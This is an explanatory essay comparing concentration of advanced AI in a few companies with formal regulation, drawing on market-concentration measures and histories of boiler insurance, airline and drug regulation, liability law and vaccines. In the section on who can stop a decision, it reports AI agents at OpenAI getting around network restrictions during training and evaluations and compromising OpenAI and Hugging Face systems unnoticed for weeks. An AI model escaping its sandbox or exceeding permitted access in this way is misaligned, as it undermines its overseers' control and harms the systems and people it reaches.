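# Control over advanced AI: concentration in large companies compared with formal regulation

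## What control over AI means and what is being compared

A few companies build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, and people inside these companies decide what to train, how to test it and when to release it. People disagree about whether this arrangement will last, whether it is dangerous and what governments can do about it. One view, called the concentration claim here, is that control of advanced AI, and responsibility for it, will gather in a few large companies with or without formal rules. Its supporters argue that development costs too much for anyone else, and that courts, customers and public opinion will restrain the companies that remain. Opponents expect private pressure to fail unless binding public rules back it. Others think the rules themselves cause the concentration, since small companies cannot afford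 the compliance departments that large ones can.

The debate tends to conflate three things: how few firms there are, who can stop a dangerous decision, and who is responsible for the harm if nobody stops it. These can vary independently. A monopolist may employ a safety officer with the power to halt a launch, and there may be nobody with that power in a market of fifty firms. A hospital may have to pay for harm caused by a model that it did not build and cannot change.

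### How few firms there are

The number of frontier AI developers depends on how capable a model must be to count as frontier. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by what it can do and sets no fixed threshold for size or computing power. Because a frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time, a company can stop being a frontier developer without its models getting any worse.

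Open-weight models complicate the count further because anyone can download their parameters, the numbers set during training, and run the models themselves. A company with a closed model sells access to it and keeps it on computers the company controls. An open-weight developer may have no customers in the usual sense, yet its model may be running in thousands of places.

For ordinary markets economists have a standard measure of concentration, meaning the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. It is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. Take each firm's market share in per cent, square it, and add up the squares:

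HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Four firms with 25 per cent of the market each have a Herfindahl-Hirschman Index of 4 × 25² = 2,500. Ten equal firms, the example in the Minneapolis Fed's *A widget example of the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2000), score 10 × 10² = 1,000. In general, n equal firms score 10,000 divided by n, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and a market of very many tiny firms scores close to zero. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so four unequal firms score higher than four equal ones. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* gives the example of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 per cent, which score 2,600.

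The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which review mergers in the United States, treat a market that scores above 1,800 as highly concentrated and one between 1,000 and 1,800 as moderately concentrated. A market of five equal firms (2,000) is therefore highly concentrated, and one of six (about 1,667) is moderately concentrated. In a highly concentrated market, the agencies presume that a merger adding more than 100 points is likely to increase market power. A merger adds twice the product of the two firms' shares, so a firm with 10 per cent that buys one with 6 per cent adds 120. Before the agencies adopted these thresholds in 2023, the presumption applied only when the score was above 2,500 and the increase was more than 200 (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The second Trump administration kept the 2023 guidelines, according to The Global Legal Post. *US FTC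 leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals* (Brown, 2026) quotes an FTC lawyer who described them as particularly useful for AI mergers.

The presumption applies only to mergers, so a company that reaches a 60 per cent share by outselling its rivals does not trigger it. The index also depends on which market is measured, and AI has several, each built on the one below. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) puts Nvidia's share of AI chip design at 80 to 95 per cent. That share alone gives chip design an HHI of at least 6,400, however many companies train models on those chips. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) makes the same point about cloud computing and distribution, where a customer may choose among several models that all depend on one supplier further down. So a low HHI for chatbots would be weak evidence that power over AI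 is spread widely.

### Who can stop a decision

A firm that "controls" 60 per cent of a market does not necessarily have its technology under control, though the two meanings are easily confused. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability of identifiable people or institutions to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision behind it, and prevent or interrupt the action "while intervention can still alter the outcome". The definition also requires them to answer for failing to use that power. Someone who can only warn, audit or recommend therefore has useful influence but no control.

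The definition also separates the technical question of whether anyone can monitor the system and shut it down from the institutional question of whether anyone has the information, authority, independence and time to order a shutdown. A working off switch provides little control if the only person allowed to use it would lose a year's bonus by doing so.

An incident at OpenAI shows how the time condition can fail. Between May and July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) got around network restrictions during the company's internal training and evaluations. They compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. OpenAI's managers could presumably have halted the tests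 on any day in between, but for about two months they did not know they had a reason to.

Control over advanced AI is currently divided. Companies build the systems and make decisions about them, outside evaluators can examine them and warn of problems, and governments can forbid them, but only within their own borders. Rosenbacke and colleagues found no laboratory that had described who outside the company could stop anything. (Three of the four researchers work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in the remedy they propose, but their definition of control can be judged separately.) They also observe that each laboratory can slow its own work but not the work of the others. Concentrating AI in a few companies therefore doesn't ensure control, because four companies in a race may all move faster than any of them thinks wise. Open weights create a different gap, since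 nobody can recall them once they are public and there is no single company in which to place a supervisor.

### Who answers for harm

Accountability means having to explain a decision to someone who can impose a consequence, such as an order to fix the problem, a fine, a dismissal or a payment to the victims. A company that publishes a candid report on an accident and then carries on as before, without consequence, has explained itself but has not been held accountable. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened, is one form of accountability.

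The party that can stop an action is often not the one that answers for it. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, calls one version of this mismatch "authority without consequence", in which a model's developer sets the limits on what it will do, but the bank or hospital that uses it answers to regulators and injured customers. Wang would keep developers in charge of withholding dangerous capabilities but give the final say over a particular action to the organisation that bears its consequences. The paper also promotes Wang's own control system, which depends on this division. The mismatch is still real, and legislators have had to address it. The European Union's AI Act puts duties on providers, who develop the models, and separate duties on deployers, who use them and must organise human oversight, monitor the system and keep logs. Responsibility can therefore spread across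 thousands of organisations even when only five develop the models.

For catastrophic risk, controls need to work before the harm occurs, because no court can bring back lives lost on a mass scale or undo the release of a dangerous system. The threat of a later penalty helps only if it makes somebody more careful beforehand. If a few companies do end up holding advanced AI, safety will depend heavily on whether anyone can stop them before they take an irreversible step.

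### Private pressures and formal rules

The concentration claim rests mainly on six private pressures. The first is the cost of scale. A developer must pay for chips, data centres, electricity and scarce staff before it earns anything from a new model. Marciniak describes a cycle in which computing power makes better models, better models bring in customers, and the revenue pays for more computing power. If this process ran to its end, the result would be a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more.

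The other five pressures act mainly on how the surviving firms behave:

- Customers can refuse to buy from a developer that cannot show who checked its model.
- Investors can withhold money or vote against the management.
- Insurers can raise their prices or decline to cover a risk.
- Victims can sue, and a company that expects to lose in court has a reason to take care, unless it is judgment-proof, with assets smaller than the harm it could cause.
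- An angry public can abandon a product, make recruitment harder and get the attention of politicians.

Buyers, insurers and owners do not all push AI companies towards caution. Investors have so far paid for speed, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, who cite an estimate by the news site The Information that Anthropic signed computing deals worth up to $517 billion in eleven months. Deals of that size make sense only if the business keeps growing fast. Rosenbacke and colleagues hope for a race to the top, in which the laboratory with the best oversight wins the most cautious customers, but they concede that it will not happen by itself. Unless buyers, insurers and owners ask hard questions and act on the answers, the first company to improve its oversight will spend money without getting anything in return.

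Formal regulation consists of binding public rules that a state sets in advance and enforces through one of its bodies. The mildest kind is disclosure. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in late 2025, require large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents or face civil penalties. Mandatory testing goes further. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that developers report the results of compulsory red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Under licensing, a company needs official permission before it acts, as in aerospace and nuclear power. Some researchers want this for the largest training runs, though Curl and Rozenshtein classify the idea as speculative. Bans forbid an activity outright, and nearly every American state now bans sexual deepfakes of people who have not consented.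 Regulation is heavy when a product may not be sold, or a firm may not enter the market, without official approval. Licensing is the clearest case, but a mandatory test also counts if failing it blocks the release.

Self-regulation, the rules that firms or their associations set and enforce on themselves, falls between private pressure and formal rules. For example, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy names levels of capability at which the company must write risk reports and obtain approval from its executives. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve companies that published or updated a document of this general type in 2025, and adds that most risk management is still voluntary. The line between self-regulation and formal rules is already becoming less clear, since SB 53 makes it a legal duty for a company to publish a framework it has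 written itself.

Private control of AI, through liability, contracts and customer pressure, also depends on law. Legislatures and judges decide who may sue, what a plaintiff must prove and how much a defendant pays, and a company's contracts with its insurer and customers have value because courts will enforce them. Even customer pressure often has a statute behind it. A bank, for example, asks hard questions about an AI system partly because its own regulator will question the bank. Private control and formal regulation differ in when the law acts and who sets it in motion. Under regulation an official acts before the harm, while under liability a victim acts after it. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that this difference also determines who pays first. Advance rules cost developers money, which they usually pass on to customers, whereas a system that waits for lawsuits leaves injured people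 to bear the loss until they win, if they can afford to sue at all.

### The concentration claim in four parts

The claim is too loose to test as a whole. It combines four statements, any of which could be true while the others are false.

1. Few frontier developers will remain. A count of developers or an HHI can check this, provided one says which layer of the industry it covers. New companies that reach the frontier and stay there would count against it.
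2. Courts, customers and the public will hold those few responsible. Here the evidence is damages paid, contracts lost and, above all, conduct that changed as a result. Lawsuits filed prove little.
3. The companies' internal rules will work as the real regulation. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) gives this some support: private firms make many of the most consequential decisions about frontier AI, including what to build, how fast and with which safeguards. But making the decisions is different from restraining them. The test is whether a company's own rule has ever stopped something the company wanted to do.
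4. Formal rules will change little, or will speed the process up. These are two predictions, and they conflict. If rules change nothing, they cannot also drive small firms out. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) takes the stronger line, that strict frontier regulation would shut out everyone except the staff of a few companies and lock in those companies' dominance.

The stronger version of part 4 has a plausible mechanism. Oversight has fixed costs, and even Rosenbacke and colleagues, who want more of it, accept that the largest laboratories can most easily afford them. Part 1, however, gives the other side some support. A regulator can watch five companies more easily than five hundred, and Curl and Rozenshtein note that large firms also have more capacity to comply and more reputation to lose. But they also cite the legal scholar Tim Wu's argument that concentrated industries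 gain enough lobbying power to influence their regulators' decisions, which is known as regulatory capture.

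## Boilers, airlines and drugs, 1866 to the 1990s

The dispute over private pressure and public rules is much older than AI and has a long history in three American industries. Insurers inspected factory boilers for about forty years before any state wrote a detailed boiler code. The federal government, by contrast, regulated airlines and drug makers heavily. From 1938 a new airline needed a federal certificate to fly between states, and from 1962 a drug maker had to convince officials that a new drug worked before selling it.

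### Boilers: an insurer as inspector

A steam boiler can burst if one of its metal plates cracks or wears thin. In the 1850s, boilers exploded in the United States almost once every four days, according to *The History of Hartford Steam Boiler* by Munich Re, which owns the insurer. Factory owners mostly regarded explosions as acts of God and expected to lose a worker or two. The worst disaster came in 1865, when the boilers of the Mississippi steamboat *Sultana* exploded and killed more than 1,800 people. Congress had put steamboat boilers under federal inspection more than a decade earlier, but that did not prevent the disaster.

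A club of business and civic leaders in Hartford, Connecticut, thought engineers could find the causes of boiler explosions. Its members founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company on 30 June 1866. They wanted better standards, regular inspections and a financial guarantee. Carrier Management (2023), an insurance trade publication, describes the guarantee as a way to encourage the inspections. *Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* recounts that a steam users' association in Manchester had already offered inspections without cover for losses, and that in 1859 another British company became the first to add an insurance policy.

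A hypothetical example shows how this can reduce accidents. Suppose a boiler has a 2 per cent chance of exploding each year, and an explosion would cost 50,000 dollars. The expected loss is 1,000 dollars a year, and the insurer must charge at least that much to stay in business. An inspector finds a fractured plate, and replacing it would halve the risk. The expected loss would fall to 500 dollars, so the insurer can offer a lower premium to an owner who makes the repair, or refuse to renew the policy of one who doesn't. Insurance also helps when the owner is judgment-proof, meaning too poor to pay the full damages. An owner with only 10,000 dollars has a financial reason to worry about just a fifth of the harm, while an insurer that has promised to cover all of it has a reason to worry about the rest.

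Insurance also gives owners less reason to prevent losses, because they no longer bear them. Economists call this moral hazard, and it grows as cover becomes more generous. Insurers counter it with deductibles, individual pricing, monitoring and policy conditions, and some pay for safety research. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that insurance reduces harm on balance only when these efforts outweigh the moral hazard. Trout, who works for an AI underwriting company, expects the best results for catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than the firm's customers, because customers do little to discipline a firm for such accidents. But some insurers have underpriced risks to win business, and others have encouraged clients to comply only on paper or hide information.

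Hartford's early record looks successful. According to Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance*, the company had about 2,500 boilers under its care in 1869 and reported slight damage to just one in a month, which it repaired at its own expense. HackerNoon's *The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company* (2023) reprints figures for January 1871 from a magazine of the time. Inspectors examined 1,030 boilers that month and found 431 defects, 163 of which they regarded as dangerous, or about one dangerous defect for every six boilers. The method was limited, because they looked inside only 363 of the boilers. Over time the company's "Hartford Standards" became the usual specifications for designing, building and maintaining boilers, according to Munich Re's *The history of HSB*.

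But an inspector from Hartford could not close a factory. The company could cancel a policy, but an owner who disliked its advice could go without insurance. In March 1905, a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Massachusetts introduced compulsory boiler rules two years later. Other states followed, and boiler makers faced the prospect of different rules in each one. In 1914, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers produced a common code, which states adopted into law over many years. State inspectors could then enforce rules written by private engineers, even against owners who had never bought insurance.

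It is hard to say how much of the later improvement in safety was due to the insurers. The 1869 report covers only boilers that the company had agreed to insure, and owners who paid for inspections were probably more careful than the rest. The national rate for the 1850s covers good and bad boilers alike, so comparing the two would overstate the company's effect. Raw counts of explosions over a longer period are also hard to interpret, because the number of boilers was growing fast and their materials were improving. A fair test would compare insured and uninsured boilers of the same age and type, before and after each state's law. Without that comparison, any percentage would be a guess. The insurers can reasonably take credit for showing that explosions had preventable causes, and for building up the inspectors and standards before the states acted. The state laws reached the owners who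 had stayed uninsured, so the insurers can't take credit for any safety gains among them.

### Airlines: forty years behind a closed door

The Civil Aeronautics Board, which dates from 1938, decided which airlines could fly, on which routes and at what fares. Its supporters feared that unregulated airlines would crowd onto the busiest routes and abandon small towns. They also thought that airlines in a price war might skimp on safety and maintenance, a worry that the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission attributes to the Congress that passed the 1938 law.

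The board let the sixteen existing airlines keep their routes, and over the next four decades it refused nearly a hundred petitions for new service. It could keep a new airline out without anyone showing that the airline was unsafe. Stigler noted in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that the board had not allowed a single new trunk line, meaning a major long-distance carrier. Mergers reduced the original sixteen airlines to ten by 1978. This is an especially clear case of formal rules keeping an industry concentrated.

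In 1975 the board's new chairman, John Robson, proposed an experiment with freer entry, and in 1978 Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act, which phased out control of routes and fares and eventually abolished the board. The established airlines quickly reorganised, moving their aircraft to a few large hub airports, where passengers change planes. By March 1983 the fifteen major carriers still served only 42.8 per cent of the pairs of cities they had served five years earlier. The average major hub had seven major carriers at deregulation and ten by 1983, so travellers there had more choice.

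Opening the market didn't keep many small airlines in business for long, though. People Express, the best known of the newcomers, started flying in 1981 and was bought by a larger group five years later. Others failed or merged, and by the end of the decade the biggest carriers held a larger share of national traffic than they had in 1978. Supporters of the concentration claim can fairly cite this, since the industry became concentrated in a few firms with no board to protect them. But these firms had to keep winning passengers from rivals who were free to enter the market, whereas a large airline before 1978 only had to keep its certificate.

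The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out in an analysis that Congress had deregulated only fares and entry. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) kept its safety rules and its power to enforce them, including its certification of aircraft, which some people now hold up as a model for AI. Competition could therefore make flying more dangerous only indirectly. Under the board, airlines that could not compete on price competed on service, and some people suspected that the good safety record was part of that service. Rose, an MIT economist who studied deregulation's effect on safety for years, describes the concern that safety and economic regulation might be inextricably linked, in which case price wars would reduce maintenance budgets.

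From 1968 to 1978 American airlines had 387 accidents, which killed 1,955 people. From 1979 to 1989, after deregulation, they had 237 accidents and 1,139 deaths, though far more people were flying. The rate fell from 6.5 to 3.5 accidents per million departures. This doesn't show that deregulation made flying safer, because accident rates had already been falling for decades, but deregulation doesn't seem to have slowed the decline. Rose projected the earlier trend forward and found that accident rates after 1978 were at or slightly below the prediction, as McKenzie reports in *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate*. Progress for jets did level off after 1980, but the main reason seems to be that safety technology had stopped changing much.

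Among individual airlines, however, Rose (1990) found in *Profitability and Product Quality* that lower profits went with higher rates of accidents and less serious incidents. The study followed 35 large scheduled passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986, and the link was strongest among the smaller carriers. This fits the explanation that companies short of cash are tempted to economise on maintenance and training, which cost money now to prevent accidents that may never happen.

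This is probably the best historical evidence that a few prosperous firms are safer than many struggling ones. It is still only a correlation, however, and for the industry as a whole, good and bad years for profits showed no relation to safety. A later study of 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007 found a different pattern. Madsen measured each airline's results against its own profit goal, and every 10 per cent deviation from the goal, up or down, went with a 7 per cent lower likelihood of an accident, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*. The most dangerous position was apparently just short of a target or just past it, where a small saving could decide whether the managers met it, and a rich company can be in that position as easily as a poor one.

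### Drugs: proof before sale

From 1938 American drug makers had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe, and they could start selling it if the agency did not object within a fixed period. In 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver opened hearings on complaints that companies were making minor variants of existing drugs and selling them at high prices with claims that doctors could not easily check. The hearings might not have led to a law without thalidomide. In 1961 and 1962 reports came from Europe of deformed babies whose mothers had taken the drug. The FDA had kept it off the American market under the existing law, but some physicians had received it for experimental use with little supervision.

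In 1962 Congress began requiring companies to prove that a drug worked, as well as that it was safe. Companies also had to submit their plans for human trials, and the FDA could change or stop a trial at any point. Congress also removed the deadline for the agency's decision. The FDA now had control in the full sense, since it could stop a company before its drug reached the public.

The number of new drugs then collapsed. Companies had introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs with a single formula not previously on the market) each year from 1951 to 1962. From 1963 to 1970 they managed 16.1. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, tried to work out how many there would have been without the amendments. He assumed that companies want a certain number of drug formulas on the market, depending on how many prescriptions people fill and how much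 they spend on doctors, and that each year they close part of the gap between that number and what already exists:

new drugs this year = k × (formulas wanted − formulas already available)

Using data from 1948 to 1962, Peltzman estimated k at about 0.67, meaning that companies closed roughly two-thirds of the gap each year. He then put the actual figures for prescriptions and doctors after 1962 into the equation. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year, some 25 more than companies introduced, and he attributed the whole difference to the amendments.

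Having fewer new drugs would benefit patients if the missing ones were useless, so Peltzman looked for evidence of this in demand. If exaggerated claims had fooled doctors before 1962, demand for a typical new drug should have fallen as they learned from experience, and it should have fallen less after the law removed the exaggeration. He found little decline in either period. He estimated that patients lost benefits worth 300 to 400 million dollars a year, in 1970 dollars, from drugs that were never introduced, and about 50 million more because established drugs faced less competition. They also wasted less on ineffective drugs. On generous assumptions that saved them 100 to 150 million dollars a year, but Peltzman cut the figure by more than half because doctors stopped using bad drugs over time anyway. The net effect was equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on Americans' prescription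 spending.

The weak point in this argument is the claim that the amendments caused the decline in new drugs that followed them. Critics had several other explanations. Alexander Schmidt, a former FDA commissioner, argued that researchers had already made the easier discoveries and that the number of truly important drugs had not fallen. The economist Stanley Lebergott thought that thalidomide had frightened doctors and companies enough to cut the number of risky new drugs, even if the FDA had stopped work for a couple of years. Others noted that toxicology had become more sophisticated and expensive, and that companies would have run many of the new tests anyway to protect themselves.

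Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), objected that Peltzman's equation left out all of these factors, so its estimate of the amendments' effect included theirs as well. They compared the United States with Britain, where companies faced the same science and the same thalidomide scare but did not need formal proof of efficacy until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70 the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the United States would otherwise have had the same decline as Britain, American regulation accounts for the remaining factor of about two. Their more careful estimates were that regulation increased the cost per new drug by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3, which was more than a third of the total increase over the decade.

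That is much less than the whole decline, but it is still a large effect, and the comparison with Britain probably understates it. Britain tightened its rules somewhat in 1963, and British companies developed drugs with American sales in mind, so some of the British decline was also due to regulation.

The benefits are harder to count than the costs. On Peltzman's deliberately harsh reading of American Medical Association evaluations, 8 of 80 new drugs from 1960–62 were ineffective or unproven for some use, compared with 2 of 94 from 1964–70. The numbers are small, and Peltzman did not think they showed a reliable improvement, but the change was in the direction Congress wanted. His article did not examine safety, and he acknowledged in it that his method was inadequate for unusually harmful or beneficial drugs, though he reported elsewhere that including them made the law look worse. A calculation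 based on what buyers are willing to pay misses most of the harm from a drug like thalidomide, because the people it hurt worst had not been born when their mothers took it. The harm was just as real for patients who went without a good drug, or waited for one while the FDA's average approval time rose from about seven months to 27, but nobody can identify those patients.

The industry's structure also changed in a way that an ordinary measure of market concentration would not have shown. In *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* (1977), Grabowski and Vernon counted the companies that introduced new chemical entities and measured the largest companies' share of innovation, which they defined as sales of new drugs in their first three full years.

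| | 1957–61 | 1962–66 | 1967–71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chemical entities | 233 | 93 | 76 |
| Companies introducing at least one | 51 | 34 | 23 |
| Share of innovation from the four most innovative companies | 46.2% | 54.6% | 61.0% |
| Share of innovation from the four companies with the largest sales | 24.0% | 25.0% | 48.7% |
| Those four companies' share of all drug sales | 26.5% | 24.0% | 26.1% |

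The four largest companies' share of the nation's drug sales was about the same at the end of the period as at the beginning, but their share of new drugs had doubled. More than half of the companies that used to introduce new drugs had stopped doing so.

Large companies could more easily bear the fixed cost of a trial and survive its failure. They also had operations abroad, so they could earn money from a drug in Britain while they waited for the FDA to approve it. In the early 1960s, two-thirds of the drugs discovered in America and sold in Britain had reached American patients first. By 1972–74, fewer than a third had.

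*Regulation and Firm Size* (Thomas, 1990) separated the effects by company size, again using British trends as the control. Smaller American firms suffered "devastating reductions in research productivity". The largest firms' research productivity fell only a little, and the sales they gained as their competitors weakened more than made up for it, so the drug law apparently left them better off.

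### Why an industry might want regulation

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, offered a general explanation for such results in a 1971 article. He argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". His argument starts from the government's power to coerce, which no company has. An industry can use that power by asking for money, limits on new competitors, measures against substitute products (butter makers would like the state to suppress margarine), or fixed prices.

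Stigler thought that an industry would usually prefer limits on entry to a cash subsidy, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who claim a share of it. American oil refiners, for example, had obtained import quotas that cost the public about 5 billion dollars a year. A subsidy of 2.5 billion would have been worth as much to them if they had not had to share it with every new refinery.

Democracies can adopt rules that favour an industry because most voters have little opportunity or reason to oppose them. Travellers can choose between trains and planes each time they buy a ticket, but voters choose between whole parties once every few years. A rule that costs each household a few dollars isn't worth the time it takes to study, while the same rule may be worth millions to each company that benefits. Producers are also fewer and find it easier to organise, a point that Stigler took from the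 economist Mancur Olson, according to ProMarket (2021), a publication about competition and politics. In return for the rules it wants, an industry offers political parties the votes and resources they need. If a politician refuses favours to ten industries, each of them will fund a campaign to elect someone more willing.

People usually call the result regulatory capture, though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in their chapter on Stigler's article that he never used the phrase there. His theory covers more than agencies that start out honest and later become lenient. He thought that many agencies were working as intended from the beginning, and that complaining about their bias was like complaining that a grocery chain sells groceries.

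His own evidence was mixed. In the early 1930s states limited the weight of trucks, and the limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where the roads were good, and where railways faced less competition from trucks because they mostly carried freight over long distances. This pattern is consistent with rules that follow the interests of organised groups. But when he tried to predict which states would license barbers, dentists and other occupations first, more than half of his estimates were statistically insignificant.

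The airlines fit the theory well until 1978. The board kept out new competitors and prevented price wars, which benefited the existing carriers for forty years. But most of the large airlines opposed deregulation, and by Stigler's reasoning a compact, wealthy industry should have beaten scattered passengers. Perhaps the protection had lost much of its value, because airlines that couldn't compete on fares spent their profits competing on service. That may be right, but a theory that explains both the board's creation and its abolition needs to predict which will happen.

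The drug amendments fit much less well. Kefauver's hearings attacked the industry, and a public scandal then got the amendments passed. Peltzman, who admired Stigler and thanked him for his comments, found that the amendments had not hurt drug makers as a group but were difficult to explain as a disguised cartel. Thomas later found that the largest companies had gained. That makes the amendments somewhat less puzzling, but it doesn't prove that anyone lobbied for them.

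Stigler also expected regulation to favour small firms more than an open market would, because they have votes and sympathetic politicians. His example was the oil quotas, which gave the smallest refiners an allowance equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily input and the largest only 3.8 per cent. Drug regulation favoured large firms instead, probably because politicians can divide a quota however they like, whereas drug companies of every size had to pay for clinical trials that met the same FDA standard of proof. So a rule can concentrate an industry even when nobody designed it to, if complying costs about as much for a small firm as for a large one.

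Boilers fit the theory least well. Manufacturers had reason to want a common code, since it spared them a separate design for every state, and insurers stood to gain from compulsory inspection. But the code did not limit how many companies could build boilers, and the factory owners who had to pay for safer ones were a large and scattered group of producers. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) similarly argues that regulation in general is sometimes, but not always, worse than the problem it addresses. Peltzman also came to a less absolute position, as Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) explains. He accepted that a rule can do some good for health or safety and still weaken competition, citing the FDA's requirements as one example.

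## Lawsuits and public outrage as regulators, from vaccines to self-driving cars

Lawsuits, like formal rules, can drive small companies out of a market. Defending a lawsuit may cost more than a small firm earns in a year, and losing one can put it out of business, while a large competitor can pay and keep operating. But a small firm also has less to lose, because a court can't collect money that a company doesn't have. Leaving an industry to the courts could therefore produce either a few large firms or many small ones.

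### How much care a lawsuit buys

The standard comparison of lawsuits with regulation comes from Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, who published it in 1984. In the draft, Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, describes a firm that can spend money to make an accident less likely. The firm picks the level of spending that minimises

x + p(x) · q · min(h, A)

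Here x is spending on care, p(x) is the chance of an accident, q is the chance that the firm has to pay after one, h is the harm, A is the firm's assets, and min(h, A) is the smaller of h and A. The best outcome for society is for the firm to minimise x + p(x) · h, the cost of care plus the full expected harm. The two sums are equal only if victims always collect and the firm can afford to pay in full.

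Suppose an accident would cause $100,000 of harm and its probability is e^(−x/10), where x is the number of dollars the firm spends on care. Every extra $10 of care then cuts the risk by about 63 per cent. The firm will keep spending until one more dollar of care reduces its expected damages by only a dollar, which happens when the probability of an accident equals 10 divided by the amount in dollars the firm expects to pay after one. A firm that expects to pay a third as much will therefore accept three times the risk.

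| | Firm can pay in full | Assets of $30,000, always pays | Assets of $30,000, pays half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected payment after an accident | $100,000 | $30,000 | $15,000 |
| Spending on care | $92.10 | $80.06 | $73.13 |
| Chance of an accident | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 1,500 |
| Expected harm | $10.00 | $33.33 | $66.67 |
| Care plus expected harm | $102.10 | $113.40 | $139.80 |

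The firm with 30,000 dollars saves about 12 dollars on care and adds about 23 dollars to the expected harm, even if victims always sue. This is the simplest form of the judgment-proof problem, and it can happen without anyone at the firm being reckless or mistaken about the danger.

Shavell (1986) points out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that the problem is smaller if the firm has to pay only when it was negligent, because proper care then removes the liability. In the example, proper care costs 92.10 dollars. The firm with 30,000 dollars would still do slightly better by spending only 80.06 dollars on care, which with 10 dollars of expected damages comes to 90.06 dollars. But any firm with more than about 36,800 dollars would take proper care, even if it could pay for little more than a third of the harm.

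Insurance partly solved this problem for boilers, but a poor firm has little reason to buy it. If the firm with 30,000 dollars insures itself for 100,000, seven-tenths of the premium pays for damages it would never have had to bear. Limited assets may also lead a firm to enter a business it should have stayed out of. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with assets of 100 million dollars that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

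A regulator can order a firm to take care whatever its assets, but usually knows less about the firm's risks than the firm does. In Shavell's numerical example, the harm from an accident varies between 10,000 and 100,000 dollars from one firm to another, and the regulator can't tell which firm is which. The best single standard requires every firm to spend 86.12 dollars on care, which is too much for the safer firms and too little for the more dangerous ones. Lawsuits alone give better results than this standard when firms have assets of 80,000 dollars and face a 90 per cent chance of a suit, or 70,000 dollars and a 65 per cent chance. At 60,000 dollars and a 50 per cent chance, regulation is better.

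In the two cases that favoured lawsuits, using both methods worked better still. The regulator could set a lower minimum, of 70 or 76 dollars, and rely on the threat of a suit to push the more dangerous firms above it. Regulation also has an advantage when officials know of a danger that firms underestimate. Lawsuits save administrative costs because courts only get involved after harm occurs. In the companion article *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), Shavell suggested that real societies combine lawsuits and regulation in roughly this way, with heavier regulation of health and environmental hazards.

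However, the model takes the number of firms as given, so it can't predict which ones will still be in business after the lawsuits. One obvious remedy would change that number directly: a government could require anyone entering a dangerous business to hold a minimum amount of assets. Shavell (2005) finds that this requirement discourages firms from taking risks they couldn't pay for, but also keeps out some poorer firms whose activity would have been worthwhile.

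### Vaccines

The paediatrician Paul Offit counted 26 companies making vaccines for Americans in 1967, 17 in 1980 and five in 2004. Lawsuits explain part of the decline. In 1982 a television documentary linked the whooping-cough component of a common childhood vaccine, DTP, to brain damage. Angry parents organised, and suits against the makers rose from a handful a year to more than 200 in 1986. Two of the three commercial makers stopped selling the vaccine in 1984, and doctors ran short of it, though one of the two soon resumed sales. By 1986 Lederle, which had stayed in the market, was charging 11.40 dollars a dose and attributed 8 dollars of that to liability.

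Later research found no good evidence that the vaccine caused lasting brain damage, and traced some of the cases to a genetic form of epilepsy. The makers were probably paying for a good deal of harm they hadn't caused. Shavell's basic model doesn't cover this problem because it assumes that courts never blame the wrong firm. Schwartzstein and Shleifer assume that courts do make mistakes, so even a careful firm can't predict what it will owe and may avoid a useful but risky business. They argue that regulators can keep more firms in such markets by setting a safety standard in advance and shielding firms that meet it from some or all damages.

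Congress did something similar in 1986 with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act. The act sends families first to a federal programme, which compensates them without proof that anyone was at fault. A tax of 75 cents per vaccine dose for each disease it protects against funds the programme, which has paid out more than 5 billion dollars since 1988. Families can turn down an award and sue, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that they can't claim the vaccine's design was defective.

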